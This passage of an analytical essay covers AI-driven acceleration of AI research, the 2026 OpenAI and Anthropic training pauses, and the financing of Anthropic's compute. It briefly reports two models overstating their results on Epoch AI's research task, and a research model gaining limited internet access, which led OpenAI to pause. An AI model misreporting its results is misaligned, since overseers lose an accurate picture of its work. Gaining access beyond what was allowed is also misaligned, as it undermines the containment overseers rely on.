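Data from another company, OpenAI, offers some support. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a graph published by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that shows remarkable acceleration in pretraining over the past year or so. The graph tracks how well models predict text, so it doesn't depend on a choice of benchmarks. But OpenAI has also been buying many more chips, and the graph alone can't separate their effect from that of better research.

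Anthropic has been more cautious than METR about what it has already observed. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI has doubled the rate of progress, compared with the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In an amended share filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

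### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra calculates that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capability depends on algorithms and computing power, and if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must supply the whole acceleration. If algorithms normally contribute a share w of progress, and m is how many times faster they must improve to double the overall pace, then

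w × m + (1 − w) = 2, and therefore m = 1 + 1/w

For overall progress to become twice as fast while its other sources continue at their current rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast if they contribute half of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they contribute two thirds.

Researchers also need experiments to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and that σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 1, so the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithmic progress. Her range of 2–3x for algorithmic progress therefore requires 4–9 times as much labour. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises her guess for today's labour gain to around 10x. Anthropic staff informally report about 12x.

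Her guess matches their reports, but such reports can be unreliable, since METR's programmers misjudged even the direction of AI's effect on their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a more objective measure, reporting that engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If coding were half of research labour, eight times as much code would multiply labour by only about 2.8 under the same kind of formula. However, lines of code are a poor measure of value, and the figure predates the latest internal models.

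METR's central estimate would be hard to reconcile with a σ of 0.5. At that value, research effort could at most double without more experiments, but Anthropic would have needed 2.5 or 3 times as much. Either labour and experiments substitute for each other more easily than that, or AI has helped Anthropic get more out of each experiment, for example by catching mistakes before a long test begins.

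The conflict disappears at the bottom of METR's range, a 1.3-fold acceleration. If algorithms normally contribute half of progress, they would need to improve only 1.6 times as fast to produce it. At σ = 0.5, that would take four times as much labour, the increase Anthropic's staff reported in the spring. So METR, even with privileged access, hasn't shown whether Anthropic could keep accelerating without many more chips.

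### Models that speed up research but can't invent a method

In October 2026, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which seems to contradict METR's finding. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

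The results are compatible because METR measured how fast people and AI improve models together, while Epoch AI tested whether AI could make a discovery alone. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Suppose a researcher spends 10% of their time choosing ideas and the rest carrying them out. If AI made the second part ten times faster, the researcher would get through about five times as much work, even if AI contributed no good ideas.

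Models do better on narrower research tasks. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging. In a comparison by Anthropic, an unreleased model called Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Anthropic's result is consistent with Epoch AI's because choosing between options is easier than thinking of one that nobody has proposed.

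Epoch AI's test has limits as well. It covered one task, had a budget far below what a laboratory spends on a major change to training, and used weaker models than the ones inside Anthropic. A laboratory can also run thousands of attempts and keep the best. That would help if a model succeeded once in a thousand tries and a test that needed little compute could identify the success, but it would help much less if checking each idea took a large training run.

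For now, human judgement about what to try is probably one of the scarcer inputs at the leading laboratories. More revenue could raise researchers' salaries, but laboratories often hire experienced researchers from each other, which does little to speed up the industry as a whole.

### What happened when laboratories paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in 2026 for safety reasons. These pauses are partial natural experiments, because they interrupted one step of model development while much of the other work continued.

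OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. A second pause, from September 20 to October 1, stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI still released GPT-6 in September and had a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. But outsiders don't know what it would have released without the pauses, and it may have finished most of the work on those models before the pauses began.

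Anthropic's pause was longer but narrower. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

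The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much smaller effect on capability. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. He expects so little effect mainly because Anthropic can keep running experiments during the six weeks and use the results in the delayed run. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during that time.

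The two-to-three-day estimate makes sense only if a new pretrained model adds little to what researchers can already do with the old one. If the new model would have made research 6% faster, getting it six weeks late would lose 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days. If it would have made research 50% faster, the same delay would lose three weeks. This is a rough calculation and isn't how the AI Futures Project's model works.

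The estimate also assumes that the experiments are useful without the big run. If some methods work only at large scale, researchers may need the results of one final run to plan the next, so a delay would hold up discoveries too. It also assumes that idle chips and staff can switch to other research. Commenters on StanislavKrym's post point out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That would slow progress for a different reason and make the effect of the training delay harder to isolate.

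The same group's estimates for other restrictions suggest what matters in its model.

| Restriction | Estimated delay | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| Every new model waits 14 days before helping with research | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| Every new model waits 60–90 days | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
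| Capability research gets at most 15% of computing power | About a year | An intelligence explosion |

The waiting periods cause a longer total delay because they apply to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model as Lifland and found that a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days. Their agreement with Lifland is therefore not independent confirmation.

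The 15% limit comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). In the paper's illustrative example, a developer starts with 64% of its computing power in capability research, so the limit would cut that share by about three quarters. Taking away chips has a much larger effect than delaying one training run, because it leaves researchers and AI agents with less computing power every day. But the forecasts use different milestones, and they come from a model that already assumes research will speed up as AI improves, so they can't be evidence for that assumption.

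Anthropic's six-week delay could eventually provide evidence on whether final training runs set the pace of progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, its models gained roughly one point a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If final runs do set the pace, the next model should score about a point and a half below the trend, or more if the pace has doubled. If Lifland is right that the delay set progress back by only two or three days, the shortfall will be around a tenth of a point, too small to detect. A normal score would therefore be evidence against a large effect, but it would not confirm Lifland's estimate.

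A delay may barely affect what a laboratory learns but do much more harm to its revenue. At the rate implied by the OpenRouter data, a leading developer that stops releasing models while its rivals continue loses about a fifth of its market share in six weeks. Anthropic should lose less, because it can still improve models it has already pretrained and most of its customers switch more slowly, but its revenue could still fall noticeably.

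### What extra revenue could buy

A developer with more revenue can speed up its research most easily by buying more chips for experiments. If it doubles those chips and keeps the same researchers, research effort in the simple model above rises by 33–46%, depending on σ. If research inputs normally triple every year, the developer would eventually be three or four months ahead of where it would have been. Doubling its researchers as well would put it seven and a half months ahead.

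These leads don't depend on whether algorithmic efficiency improves by 3x or 10x a year, because each is the time that normal growth in inputs would take to produce the same increase. They shrink if inputs are growing faster than threefold, which may be the case now that laboratories run so many AI agents. A single doubling gives only one lead, so to keep pulling away from its old path, the developer has to grow its budget faster every year, which requires either rapidly rising revenue or patient investors.

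Extra money would also pay for practice tasks, expert-written data and more AI agents to write and check code. If each agent needs its own experiments, adding agents helps only up to a point. A developer can find that point by checking whether its researchers wait longer for results or for someone to analyse them. METR may have seen such data, but the public can't tell because of Anthropic's redactions.

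Some delays would remain whatever the budget. New data centres take a year or two to build, and money can't always overcome local opposition. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that such opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. More chips can shorten a training run, but engineers still have to wait for one large test to finish before they can design the next. Despite its very large cash reserves, Anthropic needed at least six more weeks to meet its own standards for alignment and security.

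## Financing: what happens when computing power is bought before demand is known

A developer that wants more chips for experiments in 2028 has to order most of them in 2026 or 2027, because a data centre takes one to two years to build or reserve. It signs the contract before it knows how good its models will be or how many customers it will have. It will have to turn customers away or cut back research if it orders too little, and it may go bankrupt if it orders too much.

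### Amodei's trillion-dollar order

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel why he wasn't buying as much computing power as his own forecasts seemed to justify. Anthropic's revenue was about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion in two more years. Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion a year of computing power and revenue came to only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). He added that fivefold annual growth or a one-year delay would have the same result.

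| What happens | Revenue when the computing power arrives | Gap in that year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue grows 10x a year, as planned | $1,000 billion | None |
| Revenue falls slightly short | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Revenue grows 5x a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Growth arrives a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Amodei probably exaggerates the danger in the $800 billion case. That company would still be growing almost ninefold a year, and could probably sell enough shares to cover $200 billion. The last two cases are much harder to survive, because the company would have to raise several times its annual revenue from investors who had just learned that its forecasts were wrong.

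If demand arrives a year later than expected, a developer's revenue for that year is its forecast divided by its annual growth factor. Leaving aside cash reserves and other costs, a developer growing tenfold a year can survive the delay only if it has committed no more than 10% of its forecast revenue to computing power. At 2.4x a year, Anthropic's pace in the autumn of 2026, the limit is 42%. The fastest-growing developers therefore have the most reason to order less computing power than they expect to need.

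### How much to order

Shops have a similar problem when they order stock for a season, and economists have a standard rule for it. Suppose each dollar of computing power earns $3 if customers want it, as in Amodei's toy model. The last dollar ordered then makes a profit of $2 if demand is high enough to use it. The developer should keep ordering until

chance of running short × $2 = chance of having too much × cost of an unused dollar

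| Use of the spare chips | Cost of an unused dollar | Chance of running short at the best order |
|---|---|---|
| Research that earns back 60 cents | $0.40 | 17% |
| None | $1 | 33% |
| None, and the waste threatens the company's survival | $6 | 75% |

The $6 is hypothetical, but it shows how strongly the fear of bankruptcy affects orders. A developer in that position should expect to run out of chips three times out of four. Its training in 2028 would depend on what it feared in 2026, even if every customer arrived on time. Expected demand can therefore limit training before actual demand does. Outsiders would see queues and high chip rents and might blame the chip makers, though the shortage would exist partly because developers had been afraid to order more.

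A developer that expects a good return on research can order more, because it has a use for the chips if customers don't come.

### Early and late buyers in 2026

Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", or spending without understanding the risk. But developers have serious reasons to buy early. Long-term contracts cost less than urgent purchases, spare chips can run experiments, and a developer with free capacity can take customers from one that has to ration computing power.

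Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $81 billion in the first ten months of 2026, close to the tenfold growth that Amodei had refused to bet on, so the company ran short of chips. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments in the third quarter, about half of its total computing costs. That spending and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations were the main reasons for an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter.

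Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much extra it paid. If short contracts cost 50% more than long ones, buying late added about $1.7 billion to the quarter's costs, or a tenth of that quarter's revenue. Lost customers would add to that. This is expensive, but far less expensive than ordering a trillion dollars of computing power that arrives a year before the revenue to pay for it.

Buying computing power late worked for Anthropic partly because SpaceX had bought too much. If every developer had been as cautious as Anthropic, there might have been no spare data centre to rent. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes the contract for SpaceX's Colossus data centres, under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time, instead of the full $45 billion. SpaceX would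 be most tempted to leave when chips were scarce and rents were rising.

OpenAI had bought more computing power in advance and had some to spare in the spring, when Anthropic was rationing its own. Anthropic still overtook OpenAI in revenue, so the extra capacity seems to have mattered less than what customers thought of the models.

Demand was strong in 2026, and buying computing power early always looks good in a strong year. That year's results can't show whether buying early or buying cautiously is better on average, because Amodei's caution was meant to protect Anthropic in a weak year.

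### Who lent Anthropic $50 billion

Despite his caution, Amodei made one large early purchase. In November 2025, when Anthropic's revenue run rate was below $9 billion, the company announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres. Epoch AI traced the financing in its August 2026 case study, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, and found almost $50 billion of debt. Lenders agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so they were relying on demand that didn't yet exist.

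About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. A company created for the deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money from investors led by Apollo-managed funds. It buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so they always have roughly enough chips as collateral.

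If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, a supplier that benefits from the deal, can take over the lease or arrange for the chips to be sold. It then covers any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no guarantee and are repaid last.

Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites. At each site, a project company borrows money to construct the buildings and rents them to Fluidstack, which supplies the space to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. In return for its support at the Lake Mariner site, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf.

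| Debt | Amount | Guarantor | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, senior (A1) | $6 billion | Broadcom | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields |
| Chips, senior (A2) | $24 billion | Broadcom | 5.75% |
| Chips, junior (B) | $4.5 billion | None | 8.5% |
| Lake Mariner data centre | $3.2 billion | Google, once each lease begins | 7.75% |

The A2 lenders accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than the B lenders do, which saves $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI points out that this is the most Broadcom's guarantee could be worth to the A2 lenders, because they are also repaid first. The saving is less than 1% of Anthropic's October run rate.

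These rates also roughly indicate how likely lenders thought a default was. If B lenders expected to lose everything in a default and A2 lenders nothing, the gap between their rates would compensate for a default risk of about 2.5% a year, or 12% over the five-year lease. The lenders' actual estimate could be lower, since investors want a higher return for taking risks, or higher, since B lenders might recover something when the chips are sold.

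### Guarantees from the companies that sell the chips

About nine tenths of the debt has some support from a company that benefits from the sale, which weakens Epoch AI's conclusion that financing isn't the immediate limit. Lenders who have Broadcom's promise of support may be trusting Broadcom more than Anthropic.

The guarantees would also be worth least in a slump in AI demand, when lenders would most need them. A slump that stopped Anthropic from paying would lower the price of used chips and reduce Broadcom's and Google's own sales. Google is especially exposed. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion for cloud services, whether or not Anthropic uses them. If Anthropic defaulted, Google could lose that income while having to compensate the data centre lenders.

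Still, Broadcom could lose $29 billion on the guarantees, which is almost certainly much more than its profit on the chips, so it must have thought a default unlikely. Suppliers also know more about orders for AI chips than most lenders do.

The size of later deals is a bigger problem for Epoch AI's conclusion. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe this deal as the first in a platform that could support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, that would take about $690 billion of debt, and at the same guaranteed share, Broadcom would have to guarantee $600 billion of it. The first deal doesn't show that Broadcom could guarantee that much, or that lenders would believe the guarantee.

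The price test that Hausmann and colleagues used on Brazil and El Salvador supports Epoch AI, at least for 2026. If money were the scarce input, lenders could demand very high interest from developers, but even lenders without protection accepted 8.5%. Anthropic's share sale in November, which no supplier guaranteed, is better evidence than the debt that the company could raise money on its own reputation. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, reports that the sale raised $81 billion, at a price above the planned range of $70 to $78. The shares rose on their first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

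Smaller companies may find it harder to raise money. A sponsored article in The Information, *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, reports on a panel of executives from three companies that rent out chips. Their comments support a narrower claim than the title. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said that capital markets would always finance construction when the customer had a good credit rating. Charles Fisher of Lambda thought the difficulty could be less about capital than "choreography", since data centres take years to build and customers appear much faster. A start-up with no credit rating and no backer like Broadcom could well be limited mainly by money.

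### Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments

By November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion. These payments are spread over many years, whereas Amodei had warned against an order of $1 trillion in a single year. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, and that Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of the total to come due by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. After the first year, payments average about $117 billion a year through 2030, 45% more than the October run rate.

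Anthropic could avoid some of these costs. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) notes that about $213.8 billion of an earlier total of $895.4 billion came from agreements that Anthropic could terminate or that depended on conditions. Sean adds that Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they deliver the capacity, so it pays later if a data centre is late.

Anthropic has promised its suppliers far more than its customers have promised it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of work, and Anthropic has promised its suppliers more than $80 for each dollar of that.

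The company now offers cheaper tokens to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts move some of the risk to customers, who then have to guess their own demand several years ahead.

### Cloud companies are running out of spare cash

Most of the money for data centres comes from large cloud companies, which until recently could pay for them out of profits. The credit rating agency Moody's expects Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave to make capital investments of $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. The six companies generated $644 billion of cash after dividends in the year to June, according to 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecast. The first five also have $2.8 trillion of committed spending, most of which Moody's doesn't count as debt.

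According to Morgan Stanley figures reported by the Chinese site 华尔街见闻, Amazon's and Google's free cash flow (the cash left after capital investment) turned negative in the second quarter of 2026. The bank expected Meta's to follow a quarter later. Google had been spending more than $60 billion a year on buying back its own shares, but it stopped and sold $50 billion of new ones. By the bank's figures, the large cloud companies accounted for 19% of new bonds from highly rated non-financial companies in 2026, up from 2% in 2025.

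Analysts are also raising their forecasts of spending faster than their forecasts of cash flow. After the autumn's financial results, they added $189 billion to the five companies' expected investment for 2026–2028 but only $102 billion to the companies' expected operating cash flow, according to S&P figures in 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). The forecast investment would use up all of the companies' operating cash flow over those three years.

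A company that borrows to build must convince lenders as well as itself that customers will come, so doubts about future demand can stop construction sooner than if it built from its profits. Moody's thinks most of the technology giants can afford the extra debt, and that more of the risk will pass to banks and private lenders. It expects shortages of chips and electricity, rather than weak demand, to slow construction in 2027. But an S&P executive has warned that the companies may be more exposed to AI debt than the public can see, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). If so, their guarantees are somewhat less reliable than they appear.

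### How long leading developers can outgrow the chip supply

For a while, Anthropic and OpenAI can increase their computing power faster than the world's stock of AI chips grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that they used 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Together with xAI and the laboratories at Google and Meta, they probably used less than half. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about 4x a year, while the world's grew about 3x in 2025.

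In Epoch AI's example, the two developers start with 20% of the world's computing power. Their stock grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

The two developers would probably run out of room to grow sooner. Large cloud companies' capital spending has grown about 70% a year, and chips give about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so the computing power added each year is about 2.2 times what was added the year before. The total can't keep tripling at that rate. If no chips wear out, it grows 2.5x in 2026 and more slowly after that. The table shows how long the two developers could continue before they needed every AI chip in the world.

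| Growth in world capital spending | Developers grow 4x a year | Developers grow 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70% every year | 3.0 years | 5.9 years |
| 70% in 2026, then 25% a year | 2.5 years | 3.9 years |
| 70% in 2026, then none | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |

These periods start at the end of 2025, so growth of 4x would have to stop by about the end of 2028 even in the first row. It would probably stop earlier, because other companies won't give up all their chips.

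The lower rows may be more realistic. S&P forecasts that the five cloud companies will spend $5.8 trillion from 2026 to 2030. If they spend about $0.8 trillion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, their spending would need to grow only about 15% a year after that to reach the total. But analysts have been too cautious before, and as recently as August they expected $5.3 trillion.

Once the two developers have no more share to gain, growth of 4x a year requires spending on chips and data centres to roughly triple every year. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $9.5 trillion in 2029, or around 9% of world output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. It doesn't predict a sudden stop in progress, because even flat spending adds chips every year and researchers can train new models on existing chips.

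### If revenue stops growing

Anthropic's computing costs were running at almost $40 billion a year, and in 2025 about 60% of its computing spend went to research. If that share still applies, customers use about $16 billion of computing power a year and research uses about $24 billion. If revenue stayed at its October run rate of $81 billion, customers would need no more computing power than before, but the chips Anthropic has already ordered would keep arriving.

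The table assumes that Anthropic buys only the computing power it has committed to, and that a dollar buys 30% more each year. Normal progress means that computing power grows 4x and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, assuming each doubling of either adds the same amount of capability.

| Year after revenue stops growing | Computing bill | Part left for research | Growth in research computing power | Capability growth compared with normal |
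|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $71 billion | $55 billion | 3x | 88% |
| Second | $117 billion | $101 billion | 2.4x | 79% |
| Third | $117 billion | $101 billion | 1.3x | 55% |

After three years without any growth in revenue, Anthropic would still have made about three quarters of its usual progress. Progress would stay high in the early years because the company would be using chips ordered when it expected revenue to grow. The estimate for the third year is probably too optimistic, since algorithmic efficiency would also improve more slowly as research computing power levelled off. If growth in algorithmic efficiency fell to 1.3x a year as well, capability would eventually grow at about a fifth of its normal rate.

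Anthropic could afford this for some time. Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, and the company sold about $79 billion of its own shares in November. Costs other than computing power were about 30% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $24 billion a year at the October run rate. If revenue stayed flat, Anthropic would lose about $14 billion in the first year and $60 billion a year after that, so the money would last until around the end of 2030. If revenue fell by half and other costs stayed the same, the money would run out in the spring of 2029.

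The company would almost certainly cut back before then. It would sign no new contracts, end the ones it could, and perhaps rent out chips or lay off researchers. Ortutay reports that Anthropic is likely to run out of cash quickly if it can't raise more, given the scale of its plans. Developers with smaller reserves would have to cut research almost at once.

A long revenue shortfall could slow capability progress, as could the data and energy shortages that the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) considers. But in this example, a shortfall that began in late 2026 would hardly slow Anthropic's models before late 2028. Someone watching only test scores would therefore learn about weak demand two years after customers stopped increasing their spending.

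The effect on the industry depends on whether other developers have the same problem. When SpaceX had more chips than it needed, Anthropic rented them, and research continued at another company. If every developer's revenue fell short at once, chips would become cheap, but few developers could afford to use more.
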